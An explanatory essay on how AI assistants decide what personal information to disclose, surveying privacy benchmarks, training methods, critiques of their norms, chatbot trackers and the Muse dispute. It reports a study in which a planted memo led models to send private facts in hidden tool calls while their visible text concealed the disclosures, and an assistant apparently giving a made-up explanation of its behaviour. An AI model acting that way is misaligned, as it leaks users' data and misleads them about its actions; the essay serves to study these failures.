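An assistant cannot ask its user about every fact it might mention, so its language model has to judge most disclosures by itself. Researchers test this judgement by giving a model a fictional user's profile, a task and a recipient. They mark beforehand which facts in the profile the task calls for and which the model should withhold. The model writes a message to the recipient, and a second model, called the judge, checks which facts the message reveals.

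One such profile describes Douglas Perry, who is 42, earns $72,000 a year and has mild high blood pressure. A message asking a financial adviser to plan his investments should mention his income but not his blood pressure. A message booking a medical check-up should do the opposite. Because the right answer changes with the task, a model can't pass by always withholding health information.

Most tests also measure how well the model completed the task, since a model could avoid every leak by writing messages that contain no information. The scores generally cover what reaches a recipient, not what a model exposes in its reasoning text or searches.

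### From GPT-4 to the agents of 2026

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced ConfAIde, an early test with four levels. At the first and easiest level, the model judges how sensitive people would consider a type of information, such as a Social Security number. At the second, it judges whether a described use of information would meet people's expectations. At the third, one person has confided in another, and the model writes what the confidant says to someone who might benefit from hearing the secret. The correlation between GPT-4's answers and people's was 0.8 at the first level but only 0.1 at the third.

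The hardest level uses 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each, colleagues discuss something about an absent person, such as her health or a surprise party for her, and agree that she shouldn't find out. Then she joins the meeting. The model has to write a summary for everyone, or a list of tasks for her, that omits the secret but includes a fact everyone needs, such as a deadline. GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although they were instructed to preserve privacy.

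A model might recognise a bad disclosure when asked about it and still make it while carrying out a task. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 493 cases, each specifying all five of Nissenbaum's parameters. It expanded each case into a short story and then into a simulated record of an agent reading email, calendars or notes. In one case, John asks his assistant to help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter.

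GPT-4 did well when asked whether such disclosures were acceptable, but when it wrote the messages itself, it leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, did so in 38.69%. Both had a prompt telling them to protect privacy. The gap between judging and acting may be smaller than it looks, because the correct answer to every question was "no". A model inclined to say no to anything about privacy would have scored well without understanding the cases.

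Both tests used models that are now old. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested eight models released between February and September 2026. Each ran inside one or more agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, which made 12 agents in all. The agents carried out 936 tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. These are some of the results:

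| Model | Framework | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

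These figures are high partly by design. Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to tempt an agent into sharing too much, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something. An ordinary user's assistant would leak much less often, so the difference between the 32.5% here and GPT-4's 25.68% on PrivacyLens doesn't show that models have become worse.

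In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email telling an engineering manager where each job candidate stands. The files include a note that one candidate disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017, which the manager isn't authorised to see. GPT-6 Astra put it in the email. But the coordinator had asked for the source's wording on anything that affected a candidate's standing, and a human assistant might have read that as a request to include the note.

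Comparisons between the agents are more useful because they all faced the same tasks. Every agent completed at least 93.8% of them, so the agents that leaked less were not simply doing less work. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 leaked information was 11 percentage points higher in the OpenClaw framework than in Claude Code, so a model's score in one product may not hold in another.

The agents protected conventional secrets best. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers they should have withheld, compared with 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. A hotel booking is harmless in most messages, so an agent has to notice when a particular recipient shouldn't have it. Contextual integrity requires this judgement, and the agents were much worse at it than at recognising a card number.

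### Errors that add up

An assistant with a long memory must repeatedly decide whether to share the same facts. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens over many tasks. It uses ten fictional users with an average of 147 facts each, covering nine areas of life such as health, housing and legal trouble. The facts come from invented events, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair, so one event can produce facts in several areas.

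Each user had about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. For every task, the model received all of the user's facts and wrote one message to the recipient. An average task had about seven facts labeled necessary and 84 labeled inappropriate.

GPT-5 labelled the combinations because there were too many to label easily by hand. It judged each one ten times as each of three characters from Alan Westin's surveys: a privacy fundamentalist, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. The test counts only the facts on which every judgement agreed.

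The violation score is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once when it should have withheld them, across five attempts at every task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
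| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o looks safest, but it also left out more than half of what its users needed to say. The share of a user's facts that GPT-5 wrongly revealed grew from 0.1% after one attempt at one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each of them. GPT-5 could reveal different facts on different attempts at the same request.

Simple probability explains why small error rates become large ones. If each disclosure has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* disclosures is:

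1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an assistant is wrong only 1% of the time. Over 100 disclosures, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An assistant that is right 99% of the time has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 disclosures. To keep that chance below 5%, its error rate would have to be about one in 2,000.

Real errors are not fully independent, as Guo and colleagues' repeated runs show. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one run. If every task had carried that same risk each time, the share with a leak in at least one of five runs would have been:

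1 − 0.675⁵ ≈ 0.86

The actual share was 46%, so the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. This helps developers somewhat, because they can find a repeatable failure and write a rule against it. But some tasks leaked only on a later run, so one test without a leak is weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

GPT-5 usually found the right area of a user's life but not the right details within it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the financial facts it should have left out. Other errors are harder to explain, such as messages by GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B that disclosed a divorce case number to an employer's benefits office and a withheld $3,500 bonus to an emergency room.

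When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum, it revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also omitted more necessary ones. Larger Qwen-3 models did better, but the improvement eventually levelled off. Letting a model reason before it wrote reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness. Violations rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate facts to the memory, so a user can reduce the risk somewhat by letting an assistant remember less.

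*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use CIMemories because the released data lacked many of the labels and because some memories make sense only alongside others. The dataset also has only ten invented users, so small differences between models should not count for much. The growth in errors is more convincing, because a fact cannot be made private again after it leaks.

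### Teaching models to judge better

Training can make this judgement worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to show that a model trained to be more helpful may start revealing private details unprompted, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Several groups have tried to improve models' judgement instead.

PrivacyChecker, from Microsoft researchers, is a prompt that needs no model training. It makes the model list each flow of information in a planned message with its five parameters, decide whether to allow it, and give a reason. A user or company can add rules, such as never sharing a phone number. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, PrivacyChecker cut leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o, and from 36.08% to 7.30% with DeepSeek-R1.

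The researchers then turned PrivacyLens into a live test in which agents use working email and note-taking tools. With two tools, OpenAI's o3 model leaked information in 24.3% of cases when given an ordinary privacy prompt and in 6.7% when using PrivacyChecker. In more complicated tasks with three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%.

Lan and colleagues, in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tried to make models better at judging what to share. They first prompted the model to work out which facts the task needed before replying. They then added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The training set had only 700 synthetic examples, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*.

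*It Takes Two* (2026), a later study that reran the method, gives the reward for each answer as:

reward = share of allowed facts included − share of disallowed facts included

Suppose a task has four allowed facts and five disallowed ones. A reply that reveals three of the allowed facts and one of the disallowed ones scores 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Revealing everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and revealing nothing also scores 0. The model can therefore score well only by telling the two kinds of fact apart.

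Microsoft reports these leakage rates on PrivacyLens:

| Model | Original | Reasoning prompt | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% |

The reasoning prompt alone made Mistral's replies much less helpful, lowering their rating from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1.84 and kept most of the gain in privacy. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. It leaked least initially, but it also had the lowest helpfulness rating, so it may have leaked little because it accomplished little. PrivacyLens was not part of the training, so the trained models were learning something general, but three of the four still leaked in almost a third of cases.

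*It Takes Two* begins from a definition of the ideal model. Let *A* be the facts that a task *T* allows the model to disclose, *D* the facts it disallows, and π the probabilities the model gives to possible replies. An ideal model completes the task using *A* and satisfies:

π(reply | *A*, *D*, *T*) = π(reply | *A*, *T*)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation requires a model that knows the disallowed facts to reply exactly as it would if it had never seen them. If Douglas Perry's assistant met this standard, deleting his blood pressure from its memory would not change its letter to the financial adviser.

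This standard is demanding and attractive, but it doesn't fit every case. Suppose a friend asks whether the user's test results have arrived, and the user hasn't decided whom to tell. A model that had never seen the results would reply that it knew of none. An assistant that has read the hospital's letter would be lying if it gave that reply. To be honest, it has to use its knowledge that there is something to withhold, even if it only tells the friend to ask the user.

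The definition was also a poor training target. When the researchers trained a model to match its own behaviour without the disallowed facts, it became better at withholding them but left out more of what the task needed. They therefore used self-distillation, in which a model learns from better-informed copies of itself. One copy receives notes explaining why each allowed fact is useful, and another receives notes explaining why each disallowed fact should stay out. The model then learns to write text to which both copies assign a high probability.

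The two copies' probabilities are multiplied rather than averaged, so either copy can come close to a veto. If one gives a word a probability of 40% and the other gives it 1%, their simple average is about 20%. With equal weights, the combined value before rescaling is:

√(0.40 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the results were:

| Measure | Original | Lan and colleagues' method | Self-distillation |
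|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with every allowed fact and no disallowed one | 36% | 45% | 55% |
| Leakage on PrivacyLens | 57% | 54% | 47% |
| Violations on CIMemories after 48 tasks | about 26% | about 21% | under 5% |

The CIMemories result is the most encouraging, because errors barely accumulated. But the trained model still leaked in nearly half of the PrivacyLens cases, and 45% of its replies on the main test contained some mistake. The researchers also reran Lan and colleagues' method themselves, so the comparison may understate how well that method works. All of these techniques make a wrong disclosure less likely, but a safeguard outside the model can prevent it entirely by keeping the fact from reaching the model.

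### When the recipient wants something

In most of these tests, the recipient is harmless. But a landlord or an opposing negotiator has reasons to draw information out, and can exploit facts that are not usually considered sensitive. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models deal with such recipients, using 10,298 examples that include negotiations, complaints and applications to gatekeepers such as immigration offices. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 told the other side its user's budget and the constraints on the lease.

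The test scores what the other side can work out, even if the agent never states it. Another model plays the opponent, reads only the conversation and guesses the user's private facts. Each fact has a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to how much harm its disclosure would do. Suppose the buyer of a bicycle has a price limit with weight 3, a deadline with weight 2 and a favourite colour with weight 1. If the seller works out the limit and nothing else, leakage is:

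3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 50%

Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% by this measure and GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3%. Small open models did far worse until Huang and colleagues trained them, using reinforcement learning that rewarded progress on the task and penalised whatever the opponent recovered. "Task score" in this table measures how far the agent advanced its user's goal:

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task score before | Task score after |
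|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

Privacy and usefulness improved together, unlike in many of the other experiments. That makes sense in a negotiation, where keeping quiet about a budget is part of doing the job well. Using the opponent's guesses in training also reduced leaks. When the researchers instead compared Qwen3-4B's replies directly with the list of private facts, the trained model leaked 22.6 percentage points more. Training on mathematics did not make the same model more loyal, so general ability doesn't seem to be enough.

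A prompt asking for loyalty lowered GPT-5.5's leakage to 16.3% but slightly raised Claude's, to 12.5%. When the trained models still leaked, it was often because an agent made a legitimate request and then supported it with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

An agent could also protect its user by lying. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each of the open models before and after training and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, a rate that changed little with training. They left out situations in which the law requires disclosure, such as an immigration form that asks about earlier visa refusals, so their results don't show whether an agent trained to guard its user's weak points would still disclose an earlier refusal when legally required.

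### Whose norms do the tests use?

Except for those from the loyalty experiments, these scores mean little unless the labels describe real norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that the labels mostly don't. They compared Nissenbaum's four theses with nine studies that apply contextual integrity to language models, including ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and AirGapAgent.

| Thesis | Studies that followed it |
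|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform to the norms of their context | 0 of 9 |
| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 of 9 |
| Norms must themselves be legitimate | 0 of 9 |

The studies described information flows in the theory's terms but judged them by other standards. Some relied on data minimisation. AirGapAgent, for example, treats a fact as private if the task doesn't need it. Others relied on the law, which can allow things that violate people's norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy.

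Several studies asked people what they found acceptable. These preferences are closer to norms, but the two can conflict. For example, people may not want doctors to report certain diseases, even though doctors have a duty to do so. Surveys can also record unjust norms, and none of the nine studies examined whether the norms it used were legitimate.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to the phrase "privacy leakage" because contextual integrity condemns inappropriate flows of information, not leaks, but a study can use the phrase and still label its cases sensibly. Their point about norms is more serious, because a wrong label makes a good answer count as an error.

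They also question the experiments themselves. In earlier work, they found that models judged the same flow differently when the question was paraphrased or the answer options were reordered. Some of the nine studies averaged repeated answers to an identical prompt, but none controlled for paraphrasing or the order of the options. This omission most weakens tests that ask a model for its opinion, such as ConfAIde's easier levels. The order of options matters less when a judge reads a finished message, though the wording of the task can still change the result.

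Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say these faults don't make the earlier work obsolete, and several findings hold up well. In ConfAIde's meeting transcripts, the people in the meeting agree to keep the secret, so the norm doesn't have to come from a survey or statute. GPT-4's 39% failure rate therefore reflects real failures to keep a confidence, though 20 transcripts are too few for a precise rate. Under any theory of privacy, an employer's benefits office has no plausible use for a divorce case number.

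The finding that models are inconsistent also holds despite this criticism. If GPT-5 reveals a fact in one reply and withholds it in another, with the same user, task and recipient, both replies can be right only if the norm leaves the choice open. The training results are still evidence that models can learn to follow a set of labels, but they don't establish that the labels were correct. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Loyal Agents, because its labels are based on the user's interests, but this also means it tests loyalty more than contextual integrity.

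The exact percentages are less reliable as measures of how often models violate privacy. Later tests are better in some respects. CIMemories and AgentCIScope repeat each task five times and discard cases on which their simulated characters disagree, so the remaining labels are less likely to be controversial. Guo and colleagues also checked some of the labels by hand, and the annotator agreed with 94.3% of those that marked a fact as protected.

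In one disagreement, the annotator thought hotel staff might properly learn some of a guest's preferences to give better service. In another, the annotator thought a scholarship committee might properly see detailed academic results. Personal preferences were among the facts that agents leaked most, and the law they broke most often was FERPA, which protects American students' records. Some of those leaks may therefore have been reasonable disclosures.

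To determine the norms, the later tests mostly combine the substitutes that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu had rejected. AgentCIScope starts from a fixed list of sensitive types of information, asks a model to play Westin's three characters, and then checks the labels against laws such as the GDPR and HIPAA. Westin's measure did poorly in Martin and Nissenbaum's surveys, so it is an odd basis for a test of contextual integrity. The labels also have no separate entry for the transmission principle.

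*It Takes Two* returns to data minimisation by defining the allowed facts as the smallest set sufficient for the task. This works well enough for a loan application but badly for a letter to a grandmother, who may welcome all the news even though most of it is unnecessary. None of these tests assesses whether the norms it uses are legitimate.

CIMemories also doesn't test whether a model consults the user. One task is to explain recent changes in the user's life to a close friend. The labels mark some facts about the user's health as necessary to share and others as inappropriate, and the model must write the message immediately. For the user with multiple sclerosis, the right response would be to ask her first, but the test can't give a model credit for asking.

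## What happens to the theory when the flow of data cannot be seen?

Researchers who test a language model's judgement write the cases themselves, so they know who is sending what to whom, but people who use an assistant often don't. Anyone applying contextual integrity needs to know all five parameters of a flow before comparing it with a norm. Four kinds of opacity can leave a parameter unknown even when the norm is clear.

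| What people cannot see | Example | Parameter left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | A tracking program on a chatbot's web page | Recipient |
| What the data means | The timing of a user's mouse clicks | Information type |
| Where the data came from | A fact in an assistant's memory | Transmission principle, and sometimes the data subject |
| Who is acting | A message that an assistant writes in its user's name | Sender |

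### Recipients the user never sees

Someone who types a question into a chatbot's website expects the provider to receive it. The page may also load trackers, small programs from other companies that record what visitors do, usually for advertising or to measure how people use the site. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (2026), Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, examined nine conversational AI services. They identified 44 outside organisations across the nine, and every service used at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent outside organisations material from conversations, such as web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that could link it to a particular user.

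Many chatbots name each conversation after its subject, so a page's title can reveal what the user discussed. If a woman asks how to leave a violent husband, the page may be titled "Leaving an abusive marriage". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that trackers collect such details through ordinary functions for reading a page's metadata, the information that describes the page. Code that collects the title of a shoe shop's page will also collect the title of her conversation, so the disclosure can happen without anyone planning it.

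Web addresses matter most when anyone with the link can open the conversation. According to IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, Grok and Perplexity sent such links to trackers, and Grok exposed the exact text of messages in metadata that TikTok collected. These findings show that companies received the means to read conversations, but not that they read them. *LeakyLM*, ndurner's critical post about the institute's earlier report, quotes the institute's admission that it had no evidence of trackers reading conversations. The post also argues that the findings about ChatGPT and Claude were much narrower, covering items such as titles, web addresses and email identifiers. The correction is fair, but disclosing a conversation title like the one above to an advertising company would still be inappropriate.

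*Tracking Conversations* (2026) studied 20 chatbots and found outside companies on 17 of them. A few services sent the full text of conversations to tools that replay a visitor's session. Where chatbots offered private chats, the researchers saw no content or identity from those chats reach any third party.

All this research depends on observing data as it leaves the user's browser or phone, so it can't detect what a company does with data it already holds. LeakyLM, the project page for IMDEA's earlier work, explains that the researchers left out Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini because those companies are trackers as well as providers. Meta says it keeps Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, but nobody can check that by watching the network. Nissenbaum's theory can at least describe the concern, because its norms identify recipients by role. Meta as the provider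 of an assistant is a different recipient from Meta as an advertising company, even though both have the same name and address.

People may also approve of a flow because they are mistaken about the recipient. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise interviews by Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty with 19 high-school students about software their schools made them use. Most were comfortable with it, partly because they assumed that any software a school adopted was safe. About half were uneasy about tools that monitored their devices or behaviour, and some of those tools made it hard to tell who saw the data. If surveyed about whether sharing data with "the school" was acceptable, these students might approve of a flow that differs from the real one.

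### Disclosures inside tool calls

When a model sends a tool call, a structured request to another program, the developer normally knows the recipient but the user may not. Many apps display only the tool's name or a short summary of what it did. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models put in the part of these requests that the user doesn't see.

The researchers gave two DeepSeek and three Claude models a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to make a tool call to draft a product offer. In most sessions, the model also saw a memo that falsely presented the four facts as necessary, for instance because the product could not launch without them. The researchers varied how firmly the model's instructions prohibited sharing these facts.

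| Instruction to the model | Sessions in which it disclosed a fact |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four facts | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 |

The strictest instruction stopped both DeepSeek models from disclosing anything, but the Claude models still disclosed something in 8 of 18 sessions. When a model disclosed facts, it disclosed 3.25 of the four on average.

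The models' accompanying text did not reliably show what they had sent. The DeepSeek models disclosed facts in 26 sessions without writing that they were making an exception to a rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the most language about authority and requirements but disclosed facts least often. A user who read only the text would have missed many of the disclosures.

The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The memo was an attack, there was only one task, and each model was tested once on each combination of memo and instruction. Dong and colleagues also captured the calls before anything left the computer. Still, the experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction in what it tells the user while breaking it in what it prepares for a third party.

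### The dispute over Muse and Mac messages

Sometimes people can't agree on whether a flow took place. Jason Aten claimed that Muse read messages on his Mac without permission, which Meta denied. IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, gives a fuller technical defence from Meta's David Singleton. Users have to grant Full Disk Access, confirm it in the Mac's own settings and then choose how much access Muse has to Messages. The Messages option stays greyed out until they have granted Full Disk Access. Singleton said that even a bug in Muse could not get around these protections. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access was off at the time.

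The Mac developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tried to reproduce the problem. He added code to his own app, which has about the same freedom on a Mac as Muse, to open the Messages database, but macOS blocked it. He then tried to reach the database by controlling another program that had Full Disk Access, but this produced a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably does not read the database without permission. He also thought Muse's explanation to Aten, that it had read his notifications, was made up.

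Reece's test is good evidence about the database, but software can also read messages from the screen. Less than two months later, Constantin summarised a Reuters report on internal posts in which Meta staff described Muse reading Signal chats. The report makes it plausible that Muse could read messages without using the database, but it doesn't establish that Muse did so on Aten's Mac.

Both sides accept that Muse should not read private messages without permission. Their dispute is about a fact relevant to the transmission principle, namely whether Aten had unknowingly granted a permission that covered what Muse did. Nobody outside Meta can tell, and asking Muse doesn't help because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without any record of the cause.

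### Data without meaning

A user may know who receives some data and still not know what it reveals. Nissenbaum compares how companies refine data to a food chain. Data primitives, at the bottom, are raw traces such as the electrical pulse from a mouse, a motion sensor's signal or a pair of GPS coordinates. Analysts combine these into more informative data, then combine that with other data to learn still more.

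She gives the example of a mark in the sand. At first it is only a dent. On closer inspection it is a footprint, probably a man's, with a long middle toe. A skilled tracker might see that he had a limp, or even recognise the print of an escaped prisoner. A mouse click can gain meaning in the same way. The computer registers a pulse, which turns out to be a click, then a click on a medical website, and finally a search for information about syphilis.

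People have norms about who may know that someone looked up syphilis, but none about electrical pulses. Nissenbaum therefore concedes that data primitives such as these pulses "escape CI's [contextual integrity's] privacy norms entirely". She describes a manufacturer of smart heating and lighting systems who could not see how privacy applied to temperature, light and motion readings. Those readings can show whether anyone is in a room, and combined with a list of office numbers they may show who it is. An engineer who wants to protect privacy from the start has to set limits on the readings before knowing everything someone might infer from them.

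The theory is easier to apply to inferences that have a familiar meaning. When the retailer Target estimated which customers were pregnant, it produced information of a kind people already have norms about. Nissenbaum argues that being able to infer something doesn't make the inference appropriate, while defenders of the practice argue that a company entitled to its shopping records is also entitled to whatever it can work out from them. Norms about pregnancy may even justify stricter rules for records of vitamin and toiletry purchases. She compares this with the United States government's proposal to register people who bought large amounts of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that is harmless when spread on a field but that terrorists have used in bombs.

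The theory also applies to categories that companies invent. Data brokers use the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people in the countryside with little money. No such group existed before the brokers named it, but membership can change the prices and offers a person sees. An evaluator can therefore ask whether that treatment is fair.

A harder case is software that treats people differently without putting them in any category that a person could name. Many assistants search their memory with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text so that a computer can find similar passages. An embedding of a hospital letter contains no entry marked "diagnosis", and its recipient would see only numbers. One sensible rule is to classify an embedding by what someone could recover from it. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues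 reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. An assistant that sends such an embedding to an outside search service has in effect sent the passage, so the same norms should apply.

That rule covers the text an embedding was made from, but not everything a company might later predict from the embedding. Nissenbaum mentions a project that used readings from people's phones, such as movement and reaction times, to predict whether they had an impulsive personality disorder. Nobody looking at the readings beforehand would have classified them as mental health data.

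Ordinary writing allows similar guesses. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal facts from Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time. In one example, a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" suggests that the writer lives in Melbourne, where that manoeuvre is common. If a user forbids an assistant to reveal their city, a filter that only looks for city names would give them little protection.

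People have opinions about inferences once somebody describes them. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report a 2026 survey in which Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi showed 598 people short scenarios involving information that AI had produced about a person. The scenarios varied the type of information, the recipient and whether the information concerned the person's present, near future or distant future. Respondents found it more appropriate to share conclusions about the present than predictions about the distant future, especially when these concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of conclusions about the present.

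The survey suggests that contextual integrity can extend to inferred traits, though it may also need to specify the time each inference concerns. An assistant's guess that its user is pregnant and its prediction that she will divorce in ten years both concern family life, but people may accept different flows for each. The results don't resolve the problem of data primitives, because every respondent read a description in words. The researchers also had to give the information a purpose that served the public interest, since the real uses of such predictions are often unclear. Respondents might have been less accepting of a commercial purpose or no stated purpose.

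### Does user control fare any better?

Nissenbaum argues that rival theories have the same difficulty with data primitives. A person can hide or control data whatever it means, but few people claim an absolute right over all data about themselves. Defenders of secrecy and control theories therefore still have to explain which data deserves protection, and they can't do that without considering what it reveals. Consent has an additional problem because, in Nissenbaum's words, "Choosing is not mere picking". Someone who approves the transfer of motion readings without knowing what they might reveal has picked an option without making a meaningful choice.

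This is a strong argument against relying on consent, but it is weaker against a right to refuse. A user can turn off a microphone without knowing what a company might learn from the recordings, and not knowing is a good reason to turn it off. In research on chatbots, Oliveira and colleagues found that some trackers started only after users accepted non-essential cookies, and *Tracking Conversations* found no third-party exposure in private chats. People who refused the cookies or opened a private chat therefore got some protection, even if they didn't know which trackers they were avoiding.

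Refusing to share data also has limits. Nissenbaum points out that an app may comply with a user's decision not to share GPS coordinates but still use other data to work out that the user is in a hospital. Users also can't switch off a data source they have never heard of, and if they refused everything they didn't understand, they would lose useful services, such as heating that adjusts to a building's measured temperature.

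Hidden data flows weaken granular controls more than they weaken a simple off switch. To forbid sharing a type of information with a type of recipient, a user has to be able to name both. When they can't, detailed settings offer little more than the appearance of control, and a switch that stops all collection is more useful.

### Facts that lose their source

The woman in the earlier example told a friend about her miscarriage and asked him to keep it secret. Suppose his assistant condenses his old email into a list of facts and notes that she had a miscarriage last spring. The note preserves the data subject and the type of information but omits her request. If a colleague later asks why she was away, nothing in the assistant's memory distinguishes this fact from news she announced to the whole office.

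A summary can also omit the data subject. If a man's sister mentions her penicillin allergy in an email, the assistant could shorten this to "allergic to penicillin" in its notes. It might then tell his doctor that he has the allergy, which would be false and would also disclose his sister's medical information.

Training a model on personal data makes the source even harder to recover. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and each passage changes many of them slightly, so there is no separate entry for the miscarriage that anyone could attach a condition to. A model can still reproduce some of its training text. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. They could confirm the matches because OpenAI helped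 them check the training data. A member of the public who got a phone number from a chatbot would not have that help and could not tell whether the number was real, much as Reuters could not tell where Muse's bank balances came from.

### Who is the sender?

Robb's home address went out from his own account, so it seems natural to call him the sender. One could also name Meta, which runs Muse:

(Robb, buyer, Robb, home address, to arrange a collection)

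(Meta, buyer, Robb, home address, to arrange a collection)

The choice affects whether the flow seems appropriate. In the first flow, a man gives out his own address, which he is usually free to do. In the second, a company gives a customer's address to a stranger, and most people would expect it to check with the customer first. Meta therefore has an interest in describing Muse as an extension of its user, while a user with a complaint would rather describe it as part of Meta.

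Nissenbaum, Shvartzshnaider and the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe discussed this problem on a panel at the 2026 symposium. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the discussion covered how agents complicate established ideas about senders, receivers, permissions and accountability. Participants suggested that agents may require new ways of mapping information flows.

One possibility is to divide the sender's role into three by recording who authorised the disclosure, which system composed it and which company ran that system. For Robb's sale, the record would show that Muse composed the message on Meta's behalf and that Robb had authorised sales in general but not this buyer's visit. An evaluator could then treat the flow as Robb's own only if he had authorised that disclosure. For Dong and colleagues' experiment, the record would also need to include whoever wrote the misleading memo,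 since that person caused the disclosure without sending anything to the recipient.

The recipient may also be mistaken about the sender. Robb's buyer relied on "Yep I'm here!" as a promise from the seller, and he might have been more careful if he had known that software wrote it.

### Hidden calculations and visible messages

Contextual integrity can still be applied to large language models, even though nobody can fully explain how they turn a question into an answer. The theory is used to judge what passes between people and organisations, and a model's internal calculations don't pass to anyone. When an assistant writes to a buyer, the buyer receives ordinary text. The assistant's software can record that text, along with the recipient and the time, even if nobody understands the calculations that produced it. Many flows are hidden from users only because no company has shown them the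 record.

A private fact can also influence a message without appearing in it. An assistant might recommend a cheaper product because it knows its user's income. Dong and colleagues tested for this by repeating a request with incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000, while telling two DeepSeek models not to use the income. The models recommended the standard product in all 60 calls. When allowed to choose a product according to income, the models did so in all 30 calls, so the test could detect the influence.

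Simply comparing the messages would have been misleading, because models vary their wording. The messages differed in 58 of the 60 pairs of calls with different incomes, but also in all 120 pairs with the same income. Tests of this kind need no access to a model's internal workings, but they can only find an influence that somebody thought to test for. Two models' behaviour in one task also doesn't show that such influences are rare.

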